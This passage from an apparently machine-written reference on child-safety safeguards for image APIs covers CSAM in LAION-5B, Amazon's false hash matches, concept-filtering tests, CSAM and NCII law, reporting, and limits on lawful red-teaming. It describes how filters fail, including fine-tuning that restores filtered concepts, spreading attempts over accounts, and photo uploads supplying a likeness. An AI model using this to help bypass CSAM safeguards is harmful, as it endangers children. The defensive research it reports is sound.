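Verification is the weakest point in this case. A system can confirm that the person on camera matches the photograph, but not that they are free from coercion by a violent partner. People may also change their minds after consenting, and withdrawing a character doesn't delete the copies that others have saved. Allowing nudity weakens protection against CSAM even on a service limited to invented adults.

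A service that accepts only text prompts has a plausible case for an adult tier if it reliably recognises public figures and can show that its age check works without the nudity filter. The case for allowing sexual edits to photographs of real people is much weaker, because no provider discussed here has shown that it can verify that the people shown have consented. A service that edits photographs should refuse those edits for every customer, including those approved for adult content.

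## Removing abuse images and images of children from training data

The safeguards covered so far check a request or the image it produces. A developer can also act earlier by controlling which images the model learns from. Customers cannot undo this through a setting or a contract.

Developers clean training data for two purposes. The first is to remove actual CSAM, which is illegal to hold and which a model can learn from. The second is to stop the model from combining children with sexual content, which it can do even if it was never trained on an abuse image. Concept filtering, the usual method for the second purpose, removes every image of a certain kind, such as all images of children or all images containing nudity.

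### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-documented case of CSAM in training data is LAION-5B, a dataset from the non-profit LAION. It consists of about 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, with their captions. Developers download the images from these links to train models. Parts of the dataset were used to train Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models. Google has confirmed using LAION data for the first version of Imagen, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

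*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported finding many hundreds of known abuse images in the dataset. David Thiel, who was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, discussed the method in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). His team began with the images that LAION's classifier had scored as most likely to be sexual. They sent the links to PhotoDNA, which fetched the images and compared them with known CSAM, so the team never had to download or view them. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) checked the matches. The team then searched the dataset for images similar to the confirmed ones, and used Thorn's classifier to look for abuse images that weren't on any list.

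The study found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The true number is probably higher, and Thiel guessed that it was two to five times what he had found. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team examined more than 32 million entries, about half a percent of the dataset, although they chose the most suspicious part. Thiel recalled that PhotoDNA accepted about five links a second by default, and at that speed checking every link would have taken about 37 years. About 30% of the links they checked were already dead, so earlier models may have learned from images that nobody can now examine.

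### The cleaned release

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) says it compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation, and with 3,114 more from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that the Stanford study had validated. About 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions remain.

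LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to suspected CSAM because many of the links are probably dead. The bound covers only material already on the lists. LAION's cryptographic hashes match only identical files, so its search could have missed altered copies of listed images and abuse images nobody had catalogued.

The number of suspected links LAION found depended heavily on which hash lists it used. By LAION's own figures, the two child-protection organisations' lists produced at most 1,147 of the matches, so at least 1,089 came only from Thiel's hashes. If LAION had used only the organisations' 16.2 million hashes, it would have left almost half of the suspected links in place. Some of Thiel's additional hashes may be false alarms, but the gap is too large to assume a dataset is clean because a hash list finds no matches in it.

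If LAION had removed only the links to CSAM, anyone could have identified them by comparing the old and new versions of the dataset. LAION therefore also removed millions of other entries. One version omits about 65 million entries that had very high scores for sexual content and suspicious words in their captions. A stricter version omits about 176 million, or 3% of the original, including most of the sexual images.

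The stricter version also helps remove NCII. Thiel said that LAION-5B contained a lot of it, such as private nude photographs that the people in them probably never wanted to share. A developer can't tell from these images who consented, so the only practical way to remove most NCII is to remove sexual images in bulk.

Cleaning a dataset doesn't change models that have already learned from it. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing such models where feasible, and according to PetaPixel, the company Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the hosting site Hugging Face. But people who had downloaded the model still had it, and Thiel estimated that probably thousands of models were derived from it.

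### Amazon's million false matches

Amazon's 2025 scan of its training data produced far more false matches than real ones. Amazon says it scanned billions of items from the public web, flagged 1,098,047 as possible CSAM, removed them all before training, and reported them to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376 of them (about 0.4%), and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

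Amazon's tool compared each item with hashes of known abuse images, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Found High Volume Of Child Sex Abuse Material*. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon as saying it chose an "over-inclusive threshold". A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent images (see the section on hash matching).

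The tool's precision was only 0.4% mostly because the base rate, the share of scanned items that really were CSAM, was so low. Amazon doesn't say exactly how many items it scanned. If it was two billion, the tool wrongly flagged about one innocent item in 1,830 and correctly passed more than 99.9% of them. The table applies that error rate to a million files from the web and a million from a hypothetical collection in which 1% are CSAM, assuming the tool catches 90% of the CSAM in both.

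| Per million files | Web data like Amazon's | Collection with 1% CSAM |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM present | About 2 | 10,000 |
| CSAM flagged | About 2 | 9,000 |
| Innocent files flagged | 547 | 541 |
| Precision | 0.4% | 94% |

The tool makes almost the same number of false matches in both collections, but the web data contains far fewer real matches. A tool that gives police excellent results on a suspect's hard drive could therefore be wrong almost every time it flags something on the open web.

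The low precision also says nothing about recall. The scan couldn't find unlisted images, so nobody knows how much CSAM stayed in Amazon's data.

### Why removal and reporting need different thresholds

The over-inclusive threshold was a sensible choice for removal. If Amazon scanned two billion items, the false matches made up about 0.05% of its training data. A model can easily do without them, and missing an abuse image is much worse than removing a harmless one.

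The same threshold was a poor choice for reporting. NCMEC would have had to look through about 250 reports to find one real image. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* relays NCMEC's complaint that the reports contained neither the file nor its hash. Amazon replied in a statement to Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports wouldn't be actionable. It also said it used a separate channel to keep them apart from its other reports. That protected the other reports but didn't help anyone find the 4,376 real images.

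Amazon already had a better procedure in its photo storage service, Amazon Photos, which also uses hash matching but has people verify the matches. The service reported 21,437 images in 2025, nearly five times the confirmed total from the training data.

A developer can remove everything that matches at a loose threshold, then report only what a reviewer confirms, subject to the legal duties covered in the next section. At 30 seconds an item, reviewing all of Amazon's matches would take about 9,150 hours, or roughly a year's work for five people. A company of Amazon's size can afford that, and Amazon did eventually review the matches. Amazon says it improved its detection in 2026 and substantially reduced false matches, but gives no new error rate. It has also given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images.

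### How the reports became a story about AI-generated images

Amazon's reports also distorted public understanding of AI-generated CSAM. In July 2025, the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000. The newspaper's headline said that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet, and a press release for a US Senate bill cited the article.

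Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, traces the misunderstanding to a checkbox on NCMEC's reporting form labelled "Generative AI". Companies tick it for different things, including AI-generated images, written requests for them, abuse images that users uploaded with prompts, and old photographs found in training data. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. At least 78% of the AI-related reports in that half-year therefore did not involve AI-generated images.

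Pfefferkorn's first reading was also partly wrong. In her letter to NCMEC, she treated all 380,000 reports as matches with known CSAM of real victims. In an update on 30 January 2026, she added that many of them might not involve CSAM at all, because of Amazon's loose threshold. Amazon's later review implies that only about 1,500 of the 380,000 concerned real abuse images, if the reports from the first half of 2025 were as accurate as those for the whole year.

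Pfefferkorn concludes that the number of reports of AI-generated CSAM is low, and calls this good news. But the reports are weak evidence of how much of it exists, because they cover what companies detect, and when someone runs an open-weight model at home, there is no provider to report anything.

The totals remain hard to interpret. NCMEC first counted more than a million AI-related reports for 2025, but EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* gives a much lower figure and warns that many reports don't show what role AI played. Amazon's retractions may explain the drop. Pfefferkorn wants NCMEC to replace the single checkbox with more specific options. NCMEC told her it was working on this, but that its data would still depend on what companies chose to disclose.

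### Why removing CSAM is not enough

A model might still be able to produce CSAM even if every abuse image were removed from its training data. Image models can combine things they have only seen separately, such as an astronaut and a horse. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine those too.

The Stanford study of LAION-5B, in a passage quoted by 404 Media, says that abuse images in the training data probably influence a model, but don't necessarily add much to its ability to combine children with sexual activity. It describes repeated copies of the same image as a greater concern, because they can reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. Removing CSAM is therefore worthwhile for the victims' sake, even if the model can still generate new abuse images.

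Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with the organisation All Tech Is Human, recommends that developers detect, remove and report CSAM in their training data and address the risk of including depictions of children alongside adult sexual content. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI are among the companies that have publicly committed to these principles, according to Thorn.

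Developers have a lot of room in how they carry out the commitment. Thorn's progress update, *Safety by Design* (2025), reports that several leading companies had filtered datasets for CSAM, but that more of them needed measures against combining concepts. The update relies partly on companies' own data, which Thorn didn't verify. It also reports that general filters for adult content can miss CSAM, so a developer can't assume that removing pornography has also removed abuse images.

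OpenAI says it uses classifiers to "help prevent or reduce" harmful material in the training data for Images 2.5, including sexual content involving minors. It doesn't mention removing ordinary pictures of children, and it probably hasn't, since its image models have been able to draw them. Google sells the same ability through its all-ages setting. Providers like these can realistically filter out only sexual content, not the ordinary pictures of children that a model could combine with it.

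Sexual content is also hard to filter out. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out images that scored high for sexual content, but researchers later found that the model could still generate explicit images. In another experiment, researchers removed all images of people from the training data and then couldn't get the model to produce any, but few customers would pay for an image generator that can't draw people.

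### A security test with a lawful substitute

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) ran the first detailed test of whether removing images of children from training data works. They chose to filter out children because "a person under 18" is a narrower and clearer category than "sexually explicit conduct".

They define security as a game between the developer and an adversary. An adversary with access to the model's parameters may first alter the model. The adversary then enters a prompt, receives an image, and wins if the image has the properties they want. These can include realism or a particular person's likeness, and a human judge or a labelling rule decides whether the image has them.

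No one can test every possible prompt, so the researchers measure how many attempts an adversary needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, independently of the others, then:

```
Chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − r)^n
Q = the smallest n for which this chance reaches 95%
```

A model is secure against a particular adversary if altering it and making *Q* attempts would take longer than a limit the developer chooses. The researchers give 20 years as an example. With that limit and ten seconds per attempt, *Q* would have to be about 63 million, which means a success rate of no more than about one in 21 million. This definition therefore allows failures only if they are extremely rare.

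Testing with CSAM would be illegal and unethical, so the researchers used a child wearing glasses instead, with the glasses standing in for the sexual content. A model trained on filtered data should be able to depict glasses but not children, and so should be unable to combine them.

### How many children the filters missed

The researchers tested more than 20 automated detectors of children on images that people had already labelled. Each detector used the caption, the image, or both. The table shows the results for the detector of each kind that found the most children, on samples from two datasets, CC3M and LAION-Face.

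| Detector uses | Children missed, CC3M | False alarms, CC3M | Children missed, LAION-Face | False alarms, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 41.2% | 5.9% | 32.5% | 7.0% |
| Image only | 12.1% | 10.9% | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| Both | 6.1% | 35.0% | 7.6% | 13.3% |

The most thorough detector on CC3M wrongly flagged more than a third of the images without a child, and only 35% of the images it flagged showed a child. Over-inclusive removal is a bigger drawback here than it was for Amazon. The detector the researchers chose for both datasets removed about 27% of the images in each.

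Even a small miss rate also leaves many images of children in a large dataset. The researchers estimate that at least 9,800 remained among CC3M's 2.3 million images. For LAION-Face, which has 34.3 million images, the most accurate method would have taken an estimated 11,920 days. They used a faster one that missed 12.7% of children and left about 519,000 images of children in the dataset. In commercial datasets with billions of images, even the best detector would miss millions of images of children.

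### What the filtered models could still generate

The researchers then trained small image models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered datasets, and asked people recruited online to judge the images. The judges were significantly less confident that images from the models trained on filtered data showed a child wearing glasses.

The protection was still weak. With one way of choosing prompts, *Q* was 12 for the filtered CC3M model and 9 for the filtered LAION-Face model, which correspond to success rates of about 23% and 30% per attempt. With a more effective method, *Q* fell to 9 and 7, which the researchers describe as only a few more attempts than the unfiltered models needed. At ten seconds per attempt, an adversary would need at most two minutes.

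Filtering also raised the apparent age of the children. The judges put the average age at about seven and a half for the unfiltered models and about 15 for the filtered ones. This might make a filtered model less useful to some offenders, but a sexual image of a 15-year-old is still CSAM.

Filtering also changed ordinary images. The filtered models produced older-looking women when prompted for a "mother". The filtered LAION-Face model was also worse at generating playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures in its training data had contained children. A filter with fewer false alarms solved some of these problems but caused others.

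### Fine-tuning and open-weight models

Anyone who has a model's parameters can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new images. The researchers fine-tuned their filtered models on ordinary pictures of children. Afterwards, *Q* for the LAION-Face model was the same as without filtering, and *Q* for the CC3M model was one attempt higher. The fine-tuning took less than an hour, but the researchers say that altering a secure open-weight model should take about as much effort as training it from scratch.

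They also adapted models to the likeness of a particular child and found that filtering made no significant difference. This result is less certain because it rests on three children, 120 images and five judges from the research team. But it concerns a serious form of abuse, the sexualisation of a real child, and shows no sign that filtering helps.

Better detectors wouldn't solve the problem for open-weight models. To simulate a perfect filter, the researchers tested an existing model on a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained. They couldn't produce the character with any of the prompts they tried. After they fine-tuned the model, 87 of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses.

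The failed prompts are mildly encouraging for closed models, since they suggest that a model can't easily draw something entirely absent from its training data. But a child resembles an adult much more than the cartoon character resembled anything in that model's training data, so removing every image of children might not work as well.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. The claim about open-weight models is better supported, because fine-tuning reversed nearly all of filtering's effect on both datasets and worked even against a simulated perfect filter. Thorn is still right to ask developers of open-weight models to remove CSAM from their data, but removing ordinary pictures of children wouldn't stop a determined offender from restoring the ability through fine-tuning.

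The conclusion about closed models depends more on the substitute, a child wearing glasses. The researchers acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than this and that they tested only images with faces. The real combination might be harder or easier for a model to generate. They expect filtering to be even less effective for large commercial models than for their small ones, because more images of children would remain in the data, but they didn't train a model of that size.

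### What filtering can add to an API

The researchers tested filtering alone, while an API provider would combine it with prompt checks, output checks and account bans. A few extra attempts take almost no effort on someone's own computer, but on an API each one gives the provider another chance to catch the user. Suppose, for illustration, that a check flags only 20% of abusive requests, and that filtering raises the number of attempts needed from three to 12. The chance of catching the user at least once rises from 49% to 93%. The benefit shrinks if offenders spread their attempts over several accounts, which the researchers warn they can do.

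Two common API features would weaken this protection. Customers who can fine-tune a provider's image model may be able to restore what the filter removed, even without access to the model's parameters. Photo editing probably weakens it too, because an uploaded photograph of a child supplies the likeness that the model didn't learn. The researchers didn't test editing.

Concept filtering also conflicts with an adult-content setting. A provider that sells both ordinary pictures of children and sexual images of adults can't remove either kind from a single model's training data. It could train two models: a general-use model without sexual images in its training data, and an adult-content model without images of children. The adult-content model should accept only text prompts, and it would still need its own CSAM checks, because even the best detector in the study missed about one child in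 16.

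## Legal duties, reporting and the difficulty of lawful testing

A provider can let customers loosen its filters, but it can't exempt them from criminal law. CSAM is illegal whatever the customer's contract or purpose, while the legality of sexual images of adults usually depends on consent.

These laws also restrict testing, because a company that generates CSAM to test its filter may commit the offence the filter is meant to prevent.

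### US law on CSAM

US federal law makes it a crime to produce, distribute or knowingly possess sexually explicit images of real minors, computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from them, or pictures altered to show an identifiable minor in sexually explicit conduct. The law makes no exception for paying customers or adult services, so a provider cannot lawfully sell them an exemption from the block.

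In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images that merely appeared to show minors. Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which covered computer-generated images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor and created a separate obscenity offence. That offence covers drawings, cartoons and generated images, even if the child doesn't exist. Prosecutors generally have to prove that the image appeals to a prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

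In 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images in *United States v. Anderegg* because the US Constitution gives some protection to obscene material that people keep at home. The judge let charges of producing and distributing the images proceed. The ruling therefore does little to protect an API provider, which makes the image on its own servers and sends it to someone else.

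Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it. Kale and colleagues treat AI developers and companies that host AI tools as subject to this duty. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that.

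Under the same section, providers don't have to search for CSAM. One constitutional reason is that courts might treat searches compelled by the government as government searches, which generally require a warrant. US reporting law therefore doesn't require a fixed block, and a provider that never scans will have little to report. The reporting duty also doesn't cover the separate obscenity offence, so a company that reports cartoons, as Google does, may be going further than federal law requires.

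### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act of May 2025, the main federal law on NCII, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable adult without consent, if the publisher intends or causes harm. It makes exceptions, for instance for matters of public concern. The Act covers AI-generated images that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from real ones, and has separate rules for images of minors.

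Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host user content have had to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties.

An image API that returns a picture to one customer probably isn't such a platform, because it doesn't offer a public forum. A social network that builds an image generator into its feed probably is. Even then, the removal duty begins after someone has published the image and the victim has found it, whereas a fixed block is supposed to prevent the image from being made. Under the Act, consent to making an image doesn't establish consent to publishing it, so a provider that verifies consent to generation hasn't shown that the user may post the result.

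### The EU ban from 2 December 2026

EU law will soon regulate the image system itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds two prohibited practices to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, an FAQ by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The bans apply from 2 December, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Omnibus Deal Bans Non-Consensual Deepfake Content*, which summarises the provisional deal reached in May.

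The NCII ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity. It doesn't apply if the person explicitly consented to that particular generation or alteration. The CSAM ban takes its definition from a 2011 EU directive and covers wholly synthetic material. It exempts only conduct that national law treats as rightful, such as a police investigation, and has no exception for consent.

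A provider breaks either ban if it supplies a system intended to produce such material. Ordinary image APIs aren't intended for that, so a different test applies to them. Their provider breaks the ban if both of these conditions hold:

- Prohibited images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification of the system.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or learns about from reports.

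The regulation's explanatory recitals list possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, classifiers, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Under the recitals, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent prohibited images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Safeguards therefore don't have to block every prohibited image, but "demonstrably" means a provider needs evidence that they work.

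Nothing in the amendment allows a customer to waive these safeguards. A provider that removed every CSAM check for an approved enterprise would have trouble showing that the system it supplied was adequately protected. So would a provider whose filter lets requests through unchecked during an outage, because a system designed that way doesn't "reliably prevent" abuse.

The AI Act defines "provider" more broadly than this reference has so far. A business that builds an app on someone else's API and sells it under its own name will often count as a provider. The Act calls a business or professional that only uses a system a deployer. A deployer breaks the new bans only if it uses the system for the purpose of making prohibited material, so accidental generation isn't covered.

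The AI Act's highest fines, which apply to prohibited practices, can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the amendment extends this concession to slightly larger companies.

### What the EU ban leaves out

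The NCII ban is narrower than many victims would want. It covers exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, among other parts, and sexually explicit activity, so even a realistic edit that puts a colleague in an ordinary bikini generally falls outside it. The ban also excludes cartoonish and physically impossible bodies, but an absurd background makes no difference if the person's face, voice or body seems credible.

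Editing an existing intimate picture doesn't break the ban if the edit neither increases exposure nor changes the sexual activity shown. A photographer may therefore change the background of a nude portrait or adjust its contrast. A filter could enforce this distinction by comparing the upload with the result, as suggested earlier for swimwear edits.

Providers of systems intended to make intimate images of real people need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. A checkbox where the uploader claims that everyone has agreed, like the one Sora used, would probably not be enough because it does not record consent from the person in the photograph.

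The bans weren't in the European Commission's original proposal. The Council and the Parliament each added a version in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas. The digital-rights network EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the bans through when the AI Act already had a review procedure for adding prohibitions, and that the Act still doesn't stop companies from exporting systems it bans within the EU. The export gap matters more for victims, since a nudification service can operate from one country and harm people in another.

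### UK offences and authorised testing

In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to make an indecent photograph of a child. Since 1994 it has also covered "pseudo-photographs", which are computer-made images that look like photographs. A separate offence, created in 2009, covers possessing certain drawings and other non-photographic images. As in the United States, customers can't pay for an exemption from these laws.

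The UK government proposed an additional offence in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. It would make it a crime to possess, create, adapt or supply an AI image generator made or adapted for producing CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence would probably not cover a general image API with a weak filter, because such an API is not made or adapted for that purpose.

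In November 2025 the government added a power to designate AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the IWF, as authorised testers, who could then legally check whether a model can produce CSAM. Provisions like these may need further regulations before they take effect, so a company shouldn't rely on the power until it has confirmed that the power is in force and that the company itself has been designated.

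For adults, the law depends on consent. The current offence of sharing an intimate image without consent, including a generated one, took effect in January 2024. Creating one without consent, or asking someone else to create it, has been an offence since February 2026. The UK definition includes people whose breasts, buttocks or genitals are covered only by underwear, so it covers some edits that the EU ban excludes.

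The table shows the position in December 2026. The UK entries describe England and Wales.

| | CSAM | NCII |
|---|---|---|
| US (federal) | Production, distribution and possession are crimes; providers must report CSAM they know about but needn't scan for it | Publication is a crime; platforms covered by the Take It Down Act must remove images within 48 hours |
| EU | AI Act ban applies from 2 December, alongside national criminal law | AI Act ban applies from 2 December, unless the person consented |
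| UK | Making and possessing photograph-like images are crimes; the tool offence and testing power apply only once commenced | Creating, requesting and sharing are crimes without consent |

### When executives and developers could face prosecution

Providers may also be criminally liable for what their users generate. The January 2026 study *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* examines this question under German law. Two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed hypothetical cases, first separately and then together.

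One analysis of German law concludes that the user who requests the image is the main offender, and that the person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting. German criminal law punishes individuals, not companies, so the accused could be a chief executive, an independent developer or a researcher.

To secure a conviction, prosecutors have to prove intent, not just carelessness. Intent can include knowingly accepting the risk that users will make CSAM. It is difficult to prove when moderation is state of the art, but missing or outdated moderation may be evidence of it. Moderation must be state of the art when a model is downloaded or, for a hosted service, at each request, so an API provider can't rely on a filter that was good at launch.

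By this reasoning, selling an exemption would be especially dangerous, because a provider that switched off its CSAM checks for an approved customer would create a written record of its decision to accept the risk.

The study also finds that a ban in the terms of use doesn't protect a provider, and may show that the provider foresaw the abuse. That shouldn't discourage providers from writing such a ban, because foreseeing a risk isn't the same as accepting it. A provider that enforces its ban with good filters has a strong argument that it didn't accept the risk.

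A provider that unknowingly stores abusive images isn't automatically liable, but it must act without delay once it knows about them. Someone who knowingly sells user histories containing CSAM could be prosecuted as a main offender for distributing it. Moving the servers abroad offers little protection, because German law allows prosecution of CSAM offences even when foreigners commit them entirely outside Germany.

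The study describes a possible risk that case law has not established. Its researchers knew of no pending criminal case against a provider of generative AI, and they acknowledge that other German lawyers might disagree with them. As a warning, they cite a 1998 case in which a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers had used the service to access CSAM. A higher court later overturned the conviction.

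The study, published before the EU adopted its new bans, argues that breaches of the AI Act can help prove criminal intent. From December, a German prosecutor could therefore cite inadequate safeguards under the Act as evidence in a criminal case.

### What happens after a detection

Once a fixed block detects apparent CSAM, the provider has to stop the request, keep the evidence, report it and deal with the account. The order matters because deleting the account immediately may also delete the information police need to identify its owner.

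Under US law, a provider that reports to NCMEC must preserve the reported material for one year. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this period from 90 days. This is why providers that promise to store nothing usually make an exception for suspected CSAM, as OpenAI does.

A useful report helps NCMEC find the right police force and helps police identify the suspect. OpenAI advises developers to include as much information as possible, such as IP addresses and device IDs. It also recommends a written plan that names who reviews reports, who handles urgent cases and who decides on penalties. If a child is in immediate danger, the business should contact the emergency services.

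A provider may also act against the business customer. When AWS detects a possible violation on Bedrock, it may email the customer to ask how they use the service. It can suspend customers that don't reply or can't comply. AWS also warns that customers may have legal duties of their own, so a business shouldn't assume that the provider's report to NCMEC fulfills them.

### Tracing one abuser among a customer's users

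Suppose a photo app has 50,000 users and sends all their requests through one OpenAI account. If one person repeatedly asks for CSAM, OpenAI might be able to trace the abuse only to the app. It would then have to suspend the whole app's access or ask the developer to search its own records.

The end-user code described in the first section solves this problem. Businesses that use OpenAI's Images API send it in the `user` field when generating or editing images. If every flagged request carries the code `u-4821`, OpenAI can give that code to the business. The business can then look up the account, ban it and preserve its records, while the other 49,999 people keep their access.

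If a business creates a user's code by scrambling their email address with a standard method and no secret key, the code offers limited privacy, because anyone with a list of addresses could scramble each one the same way and look for a match. A random code that only the business can link to an account is safer.

The identifier only works if the business assigns it honestly and consistently. An abuser can also open a second account and receive a new identifier, so OpenAI suggests using email addresses, device IDs and other available information to recognise people who return after a ban.

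### Who can test with real abuse material

A developer normally tests a filter by giving it examples of what it should catch. For CSAM, the law prevents most developers from doing this. Kale and colleagues set out who may do what, mainly from a US perspective:

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | Only in limited cases | Yes | Yes |
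| Use hashes of CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | Only in limited cases | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

Most people with the skills to test an image generator lack the legal authority to do so. Hotlines such as NCMEC and the IWF can help test a classifier on existing images, but they can't generate new ones to test an image model. Police can do both but may lack the money or technical expertise.

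This restricts red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system produce forbidden output. Developers report that they either test with harmless stand-ins or don't test for CSAM at all. Working with real material could also harm testers, since exposure to CSAM can cause trauma even in people whose job is to stop it.

European developers may have more room to test. According to the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's regulation, the CSAM ban shouldn't prevent legitimate red-teaming to check compliance with it. But the exception depends on a defence in national law, so a company in a country without one could comply with the AI Act and still commit a crime under that country's criminal code.

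### The July 2026 position paper

In a paper published at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Kale and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn argue that standard AI safety methods rely on access to data, freedom to test and openness about safeguards, and that child safety work often lacks all three. They describe 15 unsolved problems, including how to detect harmful prompts without real examples, how to audit a model automatically and how outsiders can check that a company's safeguards work.

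Their most important proposal is a legal route for vetted institutions to test models for CSAM in a secure setting. This would address the mismatch between authority and expertise directly. The researchers also want governments to:

- fund public benchmarks for safety tools through bodies such as the US standards agency NIST;
- require developers to disclose whether they filtered CSAM from their training data;
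- require assessments of risks to children before an AI system is deployed;
- create liability for people who intentionally build or distribute models for making CSAM or nudifying children.

They ask companies to work with hotlines and police, and to share information about how offenders misuse their services.

The researchers consider the objection that child safety needs stronger use of existing methods, not new ones. They accept that it shares many technical problems with other areas, but reply that the legal limits on CSAM rule out some of the usual solutions. They also consider the objection that legal reform alone could remove the obstacles, and answer that technical and legal changes have to go together. This answer is convincing because permission to run a test doesn't provide a reliable way to measure rare failures.

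The paper cites more than 440,000 reports to NCMEC in early 2025 as evidence of the problem's scale, but most of them came from Amazon, whose matches were mostly false. The case for authorised testing doesn't depend on that number.

The researchers warn that a secure testing route would need strict rules to prevent misuse and leaks, and that disclosure requirements without clear standards could produce vague statements. Disclosure is already poor. They examined the public documentation of 14 image and video generators and found a model or system card for nine. Only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models discussed CSAM. The sample left out the image models OpenAI offers through ChatGPT, whose cards discuss sexual content involving minors, and developers may have safeguards they don't disclose.

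### What substitute tests can and cannot show

Developers who can't test with CSAM still have several lawful options, but each answers a different question.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless stand-in for CSAM | Whether a model can combine two things it learned separately | How often it would produce CSAM |
| Separate tests of age and sexual content | How well each detector works on lawful images | How well they work together on CSAM |
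| Harmless picture on a private hash list | Whether the block works at every permission tier | How much CSAM the block catches |
| Classifier test run by a hotline | Recall on known, real abuse images | Whether an image generator can make new ones |
| Test of a generator by an authorised body | Whether the tester could produce CSAM | That no offender could |

The result of a test with a stand-in, such as the picture of a child wearing glasses from the previous section, depends heavily on how hard the tester tries. Kale and colleagues trained image models on people with a particular hair colour and on people with glasses, but never on anyone with both. A model trained on blonde hair and 1,000 pictures of glasses combined the two features in about 1.5% of its images. In a separate experiment, a model trained on black hair and only 250 pictures of glasses produced the combination more than 25%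 of the time with a more effective generation method.

The hair colours differ, so this isn't a clean comparison of the methods. It still shows why a low rate under ordinary use doesn't establish that a model is safe from someone determined to misuse it.

Testing age and sexual content separately can give a more useful estimate for a detector. Suppose a system flags an image as CSAM only if one check finds it sexual and another finds a minor. The checks have recalls of 95% and 97% on lawful test images. If the same rates held for CSAM, the combined recall would have to lie between two limits:

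```
Lowest possible:   0.95 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.92
Highest possible:  the smaller of 0.95 and 0.97 = 0.95
```

The system would therefore catch between 92% and 95% of CSAM, depending on how much the two checks' mistakes overlap. But the age check was probably tested on pictures of clothed children, and it might do worse on sexual images. If the age check's recall fell to 80%, the system would catch between 75% and 80%. The main uncertainty is whether results on lawful pictures carry over to CSAM, and only a test with real material would resolve it.

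A provider can test whether a block is fixed without using any sexual images. It can add the hash of a harmless picture, such as a photo of a teapot, to a private test list and upload that picture at every permission tier. The system should refuse the picture even if the customer has turned the adjustable filter off, and it should also stop the request if the hash check is down. This test would reveal the coding mistake described in the section on settings, which lets an approved customer switch off the CSAM block along with the adult-content filter. A similar marker could test the output check.

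Kale and colleagues also suggest researching ways to audit a model before it finishes an image. Many generators refine random noise into an image in steps, so an auditor might detect what the image will show while it is still unrecognisable. This could reduce testers' exposure to abusive images, but it wouldn't test the filter that checks finished images, and developers would still need legal advice on whether a partly generated image breaks the law.

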